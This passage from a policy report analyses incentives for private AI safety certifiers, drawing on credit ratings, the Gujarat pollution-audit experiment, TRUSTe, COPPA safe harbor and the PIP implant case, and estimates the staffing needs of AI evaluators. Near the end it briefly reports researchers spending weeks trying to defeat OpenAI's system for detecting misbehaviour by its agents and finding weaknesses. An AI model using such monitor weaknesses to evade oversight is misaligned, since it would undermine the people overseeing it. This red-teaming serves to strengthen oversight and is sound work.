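An exemption for certifiers that report a failure is a better solution, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains one. Under the act, the government must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, even if no harm has happened. The IVO keeps its licence if it reported the failure, recommended adequate corrective actions, and can show that the failure happened because the developer didn't carry them out. In the example, an exemption that always worked would cut the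 expected licence loss after reporting to zero, so the rule would favour reporting by $360,000.

The exemption doesn't apply if the failure comes from a deficiency in the IVO's own assessment or methods, so it is least certain when the IVO most needs it. An IVO has little to fear from reporting that a developer loosened a filter after the assessment, but if its own tests missed a fault in March, reporting the fault in June might not save its licence. With these numbers, an IVO that expected the exemption to fail more than two times in three would again do better by not reporting the failure.

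Under the bill, an IVO can also lose its licence for failing to file a required report, which raises *L*. But the bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The licence is therefore most of what an IVO stands to lose. The exemption doesn't protect an IVO from losing fees, because the developer still chooses which IVO to retain.

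### Competition for clients

*F* is larger when a developer can easily find another certifier. Supporters of private certification still want certifiers to compete, for reasons that go back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020). A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The government sets the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the regulators look for cheaper and better ways to achieve them. Companies can choose and switch regulators. In theory, regulators compete only on cost and efficiency, because one that misses the outcomes can lose its licence.

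A government's threat to close a private regulator is believable only if there are several regulators and companies can switch between them easily. Otherwise the government would hesitate to act. But easy switching also lets a developer quickly punish a regulator for withdrawing approval by moving to another. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to counter this by checking results itself, and they warn that their model can't fix a lack of political will to regulate.

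They also doubt that competition can survive where only two or three companies build a type of AI. The FRONTIER Act's twice-yearly assessments would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Few developers meet those thresholds, so losing one client could cost an IVO a large share of its income.

In 2025, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that competition would lead to a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers lower their standards to attract clients. They also pointed out that SB 813's only penalty for a certifier, however bad its conduct, was losing its designation.

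Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become one of its certifiers, has since argued the opposite in support of the FRONTIER Act. Fathom (2026) argues for competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The FRONTIER Act sets one public standard for all verifiers and lets the government revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice.

A common standard stops certifiers from competing by writing easier requirements, as SB 813 would have allowed, but they could still compete by testing less rigorously. Accountability for outcomes works when there are enough outcomes to count, as with car accidents. But the FRONTIER Act is about events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If lax testing raises the yearly chance of such an event among a certifier's clients from 0.1% to 2%, the lax certifier still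 has an 82% chance (0.98^10) of getting through ten years without one. Until one happens, its record looks as good as a careful rival's. The staff's objection therefore seems stronger for catastrophic risks, unless the government tests models itself. Fathom also wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

### Shopping for a favourable verdict

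Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which agencies can understate risk to win business, issuers can buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. In the 2009 version, two competing agencies serve investors worse than a monopoly that rates in the same way, because issuers can shop between them.

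Shopping among certifiers does damage even if every certifier is honest. Suppose each one misses a dangerous fault in 20% of assessments, and their mistakes are independent. If a developer with a faulty model can try two certifiers and publish only the better result, it gets a wrong approval 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). With three certifiers, it gets one 49% of the time.

Bolton and colleagues suggest that regulators require agencies to collect fees before proposing a rating and to disclose every rating they produce. California's signed law partly addresses the fee problem by barring payment that depends on the result. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to requiring disclosure, because an IVO must send each assessment report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer can't hide a bad report from the government, although it could still sound out several IVOs before hiring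 one.

Their model also predicts that agencies understate risk more in booms than in recessions. AI certifiers would start work in a boom, with plenty of new business to win.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reviews earlier evidence on real credit ratings that points the same way. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers pay and one that investors pay. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them. That is a reason to have AI models monitored by staff who don't deal with sales.

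### Paying certifiers to stay vigilant

A government could also pay certifiers itself. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used game theory to compare two ways of paying private AI regulators. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any that fails to catch an unsafe company.

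In their main example, careful testing costs a regulator 1 unit and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. Lax testing costs nothing extra and catches nobody. The payment is 1.2 units. Companies see how careful their regulator is before deciding how to behave. The regulator's profits work out as follows:

| What companies do | Bounty: careful | Bounty: lax | Vigilant: careful | Vigilant: lax |
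|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Paying a regulator a bounty for catching violators fails because a careful regulator deters violations and then earns nothing to cover the cost of its tests. It stops paying for good tests, and companies go back to breaking the rules. A government that paid AI certifiers for each certificate they withdrew would have the same problem.

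The vigilant payment makes careful testing profitable when companies respond to scrutiny. In general, the payment has to exceed (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ) / (1 − *p*ₗ²), where *r*ₗ and *r*ₕ are the profits of lax and careful regulators without the payment and *p*ₗ is the lax regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. The threshold is 1 unit when *p*ₗ is zero and 1.33 when it is 50%. In simulations where regulators and companies copied their more successful peers, many but not all regulators became careful under vigilant payments. One reason, shown in the table, is that a lax regulator earns more than a careful one once companies always behave.

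The government in this model always discovers what a lax regulator missed, which a real government would struggle to do. If it discovered only half of these failures, the payment would have to exceed 2 units instead of 1. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme needs a government with a strong capacity to monitor AI companies.

A licence can work like a vigilant payment, because the holder earns steady income and loses it after missing a fault. A rule that penalises certifiers based on harm alone also punishes those that caught and reported the fault. The FRONTIER Act's exemption brings the penalty closer to the one that worked in the simulations.

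### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors who no longer depend on their clients comes from a study of factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Plants in the study had to choose and pay a private firm, which measured pollution on three visits. The rules were strict on paper, limiting a firm to three consecutive years at a plant and allowing the state's pollution board to decertify auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all.

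Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. They chose about half of the plants at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
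- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the team also sent the same colleges to re-measure a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors.

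Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. In 73% of cases, their reading was between 75% and 100% of the limit. Re-checks found that 59% of the plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the new incentives changed how individual firms behaved and did not merely keep dishonest firms away. Some false reporting remained, however. For particulates, 39% of audit readings under the new system were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

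About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap in average pollution, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

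The team tested the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. The researchers think the parts depend on each other, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no re-checks, and auditors known for leniency would still get work if they weren't assigned at random.

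### What carries over to AI

Under the Gujarat system, payment and assignment are centralized, so a developer can't dismiss a strict certifier and *F* almost vanishes. A newly assigned certifier has no earlier approval to defend, so *A* is close to zero. Re-checks can expose a certifier's silence before any harm happens.

For the small certifier that stayed silent, *F* is zero under a similar system, but *A* is still $1 million because it gave the original approval. If the state re-checks 20% of its findings, finds the fault in 60% of re-checks and then ends its licence, staying silent carries a 12% chance of losing $10 million. That expected loss of $1.2 million is greater than *A*, so the certifier withdraws the certificate.

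Central payment should be the easiest part to copy. A state could collect a levy from developers and pay certifiers at a fixed rate. It would need a law that makes assessment compulsory, because developers could decline to take part in a voluntary scheme like California's.

Random assignment is harder with few certifiers. Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. Fathom told California's Senate staff in 2025 that probably only a handful of organisations had the expertise to certify AI. Choosing at random among even three certifiers would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one. But certifiers may specialise, in hacking or biology for example, and a newly assigned one needs time and secure access before it can test a developer's models well.

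The re-checks may carry over least well to AI. In Gujarat both teams measured the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same technology, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence of a false report. Two honest AI evaluators can disagree because they used different prompts, spent different amounts or scored cheating differently, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The model may also have changed between the tests.

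A state could deal with part of this by requiring the developer to keep a copy of the tested version, so that a second team could rerun the certifier's tests with the same settings. This would catch invented or selectively reported results, but a weak test would produce the same reassuring result twice. To find weak tests, the state would need another team to attack the model using methods of the team's own. If that team got dangerous behaviour out of the model, this would show that the certifier's finding was wrong, but not that the certifier was dishonest. Accuracy pay based on such results might therefore punish bad luck. Averaging the results over many assessments would be fairer, but a certifier with four clients won't have enough assessments to do this.

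The FRONTIER Act would let the government order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. It doesn't require random selection, so IVOs might expect a re-check only after an incident. Giving every report a 20% chance of a re-check would be a stronger threat, because an IVO that files eight reports a year would have an 83% chance of at least one (1 − 0.8^8).

Honest reports changed the factories' behaviour because the board acted on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. California has no comparable penalty for a developer that gets a bad report from an IVO.

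## The record of private certifiers in other industries

In Gujarat, researchers had planned the re-checks that exposed the auditors. Elsewhere, a certifier's neglect usually becomes public only if a regulator, a court or an outsider happens to investigate. The best-documented cases involve privacy seals, children's websites and breast implants.

### TRUSTe's yearly reviews

TRUSTe, a company in San Francisco, began selling privacy seals in 1997. Websites that met its rules on collecting and sharing personal information could display a seal, and visitors could click the seal to confirm on TRUSTe's site that it was valid. The rules required every seal holder to be recertified once a year. TRUSTe was supposed to look for changes in the privacy policy, the ownership and the business model, such as a switch to advertising.

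The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, found that TRUSTe had failed to carry out these annual reviews in over 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013 (*Complaint*, 2015). TRUSTe replied that these were less than 10% of the reviews due, and that the clients had multi-year contracts. Most had signed for two years and so were reviewed every other year, according to *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014).

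Both accounts can be right if TRUSTe was required to do more than 10,000 reviews over the seven years, or at least 1,400 a year. About that many sites held its seal in 2006. By TRUSTe's explanation, it scheduled reviews according to its sales contracts instead of its published rule. An AI certifier could make the same mistake by selling annual contracts under a scheme that requires quarterly tests.

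The FTC's second charge concerned clients' privacy policies that wrongly described TRUSTe as a non-profit. TRUSTe was a non-profit until July 2008 and required clients to say so in their policies. After it became a for-profit company, some clients left the statement in place until autumn 2013, and TRUSTe kept recertifying them. *Statement of Chairwoman Ramirez, Commissioner Brill, and Commissioner McSweeny* (2014) pointed out that TRUSTe could have refused to recertify these clients until they corrected it. Finding the error required no testing, because TRUSTe had written the statement and it was in the document under review. The reviews that did take place were therefore probably not very careful either.

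TRUSTe settled in November 2014, eight years after the earliest missed reviews, without admitting or denying the allegations. It paid $200,000, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2015) required ten years of sworn annual statements about its certification of children's websites. Each statement had to explain how TRUSTe checked that existing members still qualified and report how many new seals it had awarded, but not how many it had withdrawn. The FTC could, however, ask to see records of disciplinary action.

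### Whether the seal meant anything

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, measured how sites with the seal behaved, using a sample of about half a million of the most popular sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems registered at each website with a new email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the programs the sites offered to check for spyware. Edelman disclosed serving on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

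| | With TRUSTe seal | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

In this sample, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal (874 of 516,183), compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones (50 of 13,198), so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which dubious sites have the most to gain from a seal and can get one if the checks are light. The difference remained after adjusting for a site's popularity. It also remained among complex sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways.

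TRUSTe's rules neither limited how much email a site could send nor banned programs that came with spyware, so the study does not show that 5.4% of seal holders broke them. Some of the 50 sites may have complied with everything TRUSTe checked. Visitors to those sites would then have mistaken a narrow finding about privacy policies for a general one about honesty. Buyers could easily make the same mistake with an AI certificate that covers only hacking risk.

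TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, replying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something before approval. TRUSTe was far more lenient after approval. Edelman cites a TRUSTe fact sheet that reported two revocations in ten years. From January 2003 TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from users, and by its own account none required a revocation, an on-site audit or any change to a member's practices. Many of the complaints may have been groundless or outside the rules. But if each had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of deserving action, the chance that none did would be about 3%.

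The seal also seems to have gradually become less reliable. None of the 61 sites that held it in July 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 that held it in January 2006. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he had to assume that they had always behaved as they did at the time of the study.

A rival seal from BBBOnLine had stricter entry requirements, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. With so few cases, the difference from ordinary sites could be due to chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman was writing. It then closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. This is one example of what critics of competition between certifiers predict, that the careful certifier leaves the market.

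### Children's websites

The US children's privacy rule (COPPA) requires websites for children under 13 to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information. A site can join a private "safe harbor" programme that the FTC has approved, and the FTC then treats the site as complying with the rule. The programme must assess its members independently. This arrangement is the closest American parallel to the early versions of SB 813, in which certification also brought legal protection.

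TRUSTe ran one of these programmes and had to review each member every year. New York's Attorney General investigated the reviews and announced a settlement in 2017, in a release that the Madison County Courier reprinted as *Failures Left Visitors To Popular Children’s Websites Vulnerable To Illegal Tracking Technology*. TRUSTe had scanned members' websites for banned tracking software, but in many cases it left out most or all of the children's pages. It also often failed to pass on relevant results to members. When it did find trackers, it accepted members' assurances that the trackers were legal. TRUSTe paid $100,000 and agreed to scan a substantial portion of each member's children's pages.

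MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications* reports that TRUSTe's chief executive said the investigation covered a period before the FTC settlement became final in March 2015. This failure is harder to spot than the missed reviews because these members had officially been through their annual check, so a regulator that counted completed reviews would have found nothing wrong.

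The seal still had legal value. Six months earlier, the Attorney General had accused four companies of letting outsiders track children on their websites. Viacom, Mattel and Jumpstart paid a total of $835,000. MediaPost reported that Hasbro, a member of TRUSTe's programme, paid no fine. The case illustrates the California consumer coalition's objection to SB 813's liability shield, because a certificate can protect its holder even if the checks behind it were poor.

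In 2021 the FTC removed a certifier from the programme for the first time. The rule had been in force for two decades, and seven certifiers had held approval. The FTC had approved Aristotle International in 2012. Early in 2021 it warned Aristotle that the company might not have monitored its members sufficiently, and it judged the reply inadequate. FTC staff then told Aristotle that they planned to recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle announced on June 1 that it was leaving the programme, and the FTC took it off the list in August.

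Aristotle denied ever failing to follow the rule's enforcement standards. It described its departure as a business decision, since it had only two clients left, according to MLex's *Aristotle International says it respected COPPA privacy rules* (2021). Because it left first, the FTC never had to prove its concerns. The case shows that a warning can lead a certifier to leave within months, but Aristotle had little to lose by going because it had only two clients. A firm with hundreds of clients would probably have fought, and removing it would have left all of them without protection. Aristotle's remaining clients lost theirs without a grace period comparable to the nine months that the EU AI Act can allow when a notified body loses its approval.

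The safe harbour also shows that a company can go on claiming approval when nobody publishes its withdrawal. CARU, one of the programmes, terminated the membership of the games company Miniclip in 2015, but Miniclip claimed to be a member until mid-2019, according to the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2024). At the time, programmes did not have to publish lists of their members or name violators in their annual reports. Public Knowledge also cited a warning from former commissioner Rohit Chopra that the FTC might miss the five-year time limit for seeking civil penalties if it did not investigate terminations promptly.

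The FTC changed the rule in 2025. Programmes must now publish a current list of members and tell the FTC which operators have left, as Mondaq's *FTC Adopts Amended Children's Online Protection Act Rule* explains. They must hand over records of disciplinary action and, every three years, describe their technical means of assessing members. A parent can now check the list, but can't tell from a site's absence whether the site failed a review or stopped paying.

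### Breast implants and the duty to look

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified that the implants conformed to European safety rules. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received the implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. French health inspectors, not the certifier, uncovered the fraud that March.

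TÜV Rheinland argued that it had to check only the manufacturing process, not the implants. A French appeals court found the company not liable and overturned a 2013 judgment, so hundreds of women had to pay back damages (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). When France's highest court reopened the question in October 2018, TÜV Rheinland responded that PIP's fraud had been "undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018).

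In February 2021, judges in Aix-en-Provence ruled that the certifier TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the quantity of gel that the breast implant maker PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. They ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff in a case that involved more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

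The check the court had in mind is simple arithmetic. If each implant holds 300 grams of gel, a factory that buys 6 tonnes of approved gel can fill 20,000 implants. If it sells 80,000, the gel in the other 60,000 came from somewhere else. A certifier can discover this from purchase and sales records without opening an implant.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that European law gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. If they had evidence that a device might not comply, however, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) noted that the court clarified the notified body's role but did not decide whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. The rule leaves a gap, because the evidence that would trigger the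 duty may be in the business records that notified bodies have no general duty to examine.

National courts apply their own rules on fault, as Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU* points out, and they reached opposite results. According to TÜV Rheinland's own account, *PIP breast implants* (2023), German courts dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, concluding that the certifier had acted responsibly and in line with the applicable standards. In France, the Paris appeal court dismissed many plaintiffs' claims in May 2021, three months after the ruling in Aix. The French Supreme Court was still ruling on appeals in May 2023, thirteen years after the implants left the market.

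A discrepancy can seem more obvious once everyone knows about the fraud, which is some reason to sympathise with the German courts. But according to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, the French ruling signals that a manufacturer's fraud may not excuse a certifier if a thorough inspection would have found it. AI certifiers can run a similarly easy check by comparing the changes in a developer's deployment logs with the changes the developer reported. In the Tern example, this would have revealed the looser filter without any test prompts.

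Taking the implants off the market did not help the women who already had them, who each needed a doctor's advice and possibly an operation. The nearest AI equivalent is a model with published weights, because withdrawing its approval would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

### Suspending approval while a product is in use

Aircraft are easier to take out of service than implants, and the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known example of a large-scale suspension. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which grounded it in the US, is a public regulator rather than a private certifier, but it had delegated part of the original certification work to Boeing employees. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA told pilots how to handle a fault in the flight-control system and let the aircraft keep flying. A second crashed in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346. China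 and the European Union grounded the aircraft, and the FAA then did the same.

The grounding in the United States lasted 20 months. Before each 737 MAX could carry passengers again, the FAA required the airline to install new flight-control software, separate some of the wiring, test the sensors that had triggered the fault, and test-fly the aircraft. Pilots also needed new training. A certifier that reinstated an AI model after testing only the new version would have checked the repaired design, but it would not know whether the 300 businesses using Tern had switched to the new version or changed their own settings.

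The regulator first responded with a corrective action, which was not enough. After a first incident, an AI certifier would also have to choose between prescribing a fix and suspending the certificate. The suspension in the Tern example left 300 businesses without a certified product for a month, so a certifier would be tempted to prescribe only a fix.

### What withdrawal rates can show

European medical-device certifiers come closest to publishing a regular count of withdrawals. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) covers 41 of the EU's 52 notified bodies for medical devices. Those 41 withdrew 1,090 certificates in 2025. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) reports 714 withdrawals for 2024.

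Turning these counts into rates requires a guess, because the surveys do not specify which kinds of certificate the bodies withdrew. They could be certificates under the current EU device laws, certificates under the older laws that these replaced, or certificates against international quality standards. Two possible calculations give quite different results:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates withdrawn | 714 | 1,090 |
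| Certificates under current EU device laws | 11,292 | 17,260 |
| Withdrawn, as a share of those | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Certificates including international quality standards | 34,091 | 41,461 |
| Withdrawn, as a share of those | 2.1% | 2.6% |

Both denominators leave out certificates under the older laws, so the true rates may be even lower. On the narrower measure, withdrawals rose by half only because the number of certificates also rose by half. A legislator who saw only the two counts might think devices were getting worse or certifiers were getting stricter.

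Most of the reasons Team-NB lists for certificate withdrawals in 2025 have little to do with safety. Manufacturers closed, ran out of money, stopped making the product or moved to another notified body. Some certificates ended because the old laws ended. Four reasons clearly suggest a problem the certifier noticed: a negative assessment, faults the manufacturer did not correct, an unsatisfactory unannounced audit, and a client that refused an audit or could not be reached. Team-NB does not give a count for each reason, so those four could account for nearly all of the 1,090 withdrawals or for a few dozen.

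Even a count limited to withdrawals for safety reasons would be ambiguous. The withdrawal rate is roughly the share of certificates with a serious fault, times the chance that the certifier finds the fault, times the chance that it then withdraws the certificate. Suppose 2.5% of one certifier's certificates cover products with serious faults, and it finds 90% of the faults and withdraws 90% of those certificates. Suppose another certifier has serious faults in 25% of its certified products, finds 10% of them and withdraws 80% of those certificates. Both have a withdrawal rate of about 2%, but about 23% of the second certifier's certificates still cover faulty products, compared with about 0.5% of the first's.

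A high withdrawal rate is also ambiguous, because it can come from strict surveillance or from careless first assessments that let bad products in. TRUSTe revoked two certificates in ten years, or about 0.02% of the total a year, based on Edelman's counts of member sites. The European figures are much higher, but they include companies that closed or left and TRUSTe's probably does not, so the comparison is unfair.

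Someone other than the certifier has to check a random sample of certified products to tell the two explanations apart. US health officials do this with hospital accreditors, and the re-checks in Gujarat did it too. Without such a sample, the amount of surveillance gives some indication. During 2025, notified bodies' own assessment staff fell from 3,631 to 3,358 full-time posts, and contractors from 937 to 741, while the number of certificates under the current laws grew by half. This is a reason to suspect less thorough checks, but it isn't proof, because work on the older certificates was ending and fewer staff may have been needed.

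These figures can be unreliable. Team-NB's series gives exactly 883 withdrawals for 2018, 2020 and 2022, which is more likely to be a copying error than a coincidence. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) gives a running total of applications that notified bodies have refused. That total should never go down, but it fell from 1,157 to 918 between August and October 2025 because some notified bodies changed how they counted. If AI certifiers each decide for themselves what counts as a withdrawal, a legislator adding up their reports will get a total that changes when certifiers change how they count.

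### Who found the fault

| Case | Check the certifier owed | What went wrong | Who exposed it | Delay | Consequence for the certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe privacy seals | Yearly recertification | No review in over 1,000 instances | FTC | Up to eight years | $200,000; sworn yearly statements |
| TRUSTe children's programme | Yearly review of each member | Scans left out children's pages | New York Attorney General | At least two years | $100,000; stricter scans |
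| PIP implants | Inspection of the manufacturing process | Missed industrial-grade silicone | French health inspectors | Years | Liable in France for some claims; cleared in Germany |
| Aristotle | Monitoring of members | FTC suspected too little monitoring; Aristotle denied it | FTC | Nine years after approval | Left the programme |

Public authorities, not the certifier, exposed the fault in each of these cases. They had powers that a buyer lacks, such as demanding records or entering a factory. California's Government Operations Agency can withdraw an IVO's designation, but it will need a comparable way to find out that an IVO has stopped checking for faults.

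The penalties also look small compared with what the certifiers saved or earned. TRUSTe's $200,000 comes to at most $200 for each missed review, and Edelman found that the company charged clients up to $7,999 a year. A certifier that expected that fine would have had little financial reason to do the reviews. The potential cost of the French rulings was much larger, at €39 million (€3,000 each for 13,000 women), but they came more than a decade after the fraud ended.

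These cases became well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often certifiers fail. A certifier that notices a fault and promptly withdraws the certificate leaves no complaint or judgment behind. Team-NB's members have reported about 14,000 withdrawals since 2010, few of which can have made the news. Some were probably the prompt decisions that supporters of private certification hope for. Edelman's study is stronger evidence on this point because it compared all the popular sites that held a seal with those that didn't, rather than starting from a scandal.

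The same selection affects the delays. Regulators are more likely to pursue a lapse that lasted seven years than one that lasted seven weeks, which makes certifiers look slower than they usually are. But the table also omits lapses that nobody discovered.

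## What evaluators report about their own capacity

TRUSTe never announced that it was skipping reviews, but AI evaluators have been more open about their limits, perhaps because nobody expects them to have mastered such a new field. In 2025 and 2026 they published how long assessments took, how much evidence they had to leave out and which risks they could not rule out. These accounts are the best evidence so far on evaluation resources: skilled staff, access to models and records, computing power and money, valid methods, and tests that still separate strong models from weak ones.

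Most evaluators' accounts of their own capacity come from METR, the nonprofit that produced the time-horizon measurements. METR does not issue certificates, but its reviews of AI companies are the closest existing work to what an IVO would do.

### Staff

In October 2026 a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research finished three weeks of trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to spot misbehaviour by its own agents. They found several new weaknesses in those six person-weeks, according to METR's list of updates. In March one METR employee had spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's system. Broader questions take far longer. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. That is 44 person-weeks if they worked on nothing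 else.

Six person-weeks is therefore a fair guess for a narrow assessment, such as one of hacking risk. Suppose a certifier has approved 12 models. Each year it assesses each model twice on schedule and an average of 1.5 more times in response to triggers. That makes 42 assessments a year, or 252 person-weeks. Its five assessors each work 40 weeks a year, which supplies 200 person-weeks and leaves the certifier 52 short, or about nine assessments.

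The result depends mostly on the trigger rate, since the scheduled work is fixed at 144 person-weeks:

| Triggers per model per year | Assessments | Person-weeks needed | Against the 200 available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 144 | 56 spare |
| 0.5 | 30 | 180 | 20 spare |
| 1 | 36 | 216 | 16 short (about 3 assessments) |
| 1.5 | 42 | 252 | 52 short (about 9) |
| 3 | 60 | 360 | 160 short (about 27) |
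| 26 | 336 | 2,016 | 1,816 short (about 303) |

The certifier breaks even at about 0.8 triggers per model. In the last row every fortnightly change leads to a full assessment, which would take about 50 assessors.

Now suppose the certifier does its scheduled work first, because others can easily see missed deadlines. At 1.5 triggers per model, it has 56 person-weeks left for 18 triggered assessments, enough for nine if none reveals a fault. But a fault can lead to a retest and an appeal, as with Tern. If these add nine person-weeks and one trigger in three reveals a real fault, the average triggered case takes nine person-weeks and the certifier completes about six. It suspends two certificates that year, while a fully staffed certifier would have suspended six. The other four faulty models keep their certificates until the next scheduled assessment, on average about three months later.

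Finding a fault makes more work for a certifier than passing the model, so an overloaded certifier has a reason to pass doubtful models even if money plays no part. Quick screening helps. If the certifier spends one person-week on each trigger and does a full assessment only for the six that look bad, it uses 54 of its 56 spare weeks and finds all six faults. That leaves too little time for retests, but if it suspends the certificates first, the delay affects the developers rather than the public. The developers would complain, and a certifier that depends on their fees might give in.

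The most useful staffing figure a certifier can report is probably the number of triggers that have waited more than, say, 30 days for an assessment. A headcount is much less informative. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, which comes to 240 person-weeks a year for one company. The hypothetical certifier has fewer than 17 person-weeks for each model.

Even a team of six may be too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team reading everything an employee can read will spend most of its time keeping up. Whatever it doesn't reach goes unreviewed. Krell pointed out that large banks have rotating teams of resident examiners who follow procedures established over decades. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive in the same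 article, calling the arrangement rare and hoping it would become standard. They can both be right, since a small team is better with good access than without it.

METR also argues in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that, for some risks, periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than assessing one model at its release. The work would then grow with the number of developers, and fortnightly model updates would matter less. But an evaluator could complete few such assessments a year if each took anything like 44 person-weeks.

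### Access to models and records

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* recalls that when ARC, METR's forerunner, tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, it wrote that a reliable judgement would require the final version of the model and the chance to fine-tune it. Some companies now give evaluators more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write while they work, and non-public information about how the companies monitor those models.

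Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a six-person METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The team has company computers, office space and internal tools, and staff may talk to its members much as they would to a colleague. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

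Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's latest risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs the company's approval to publish.

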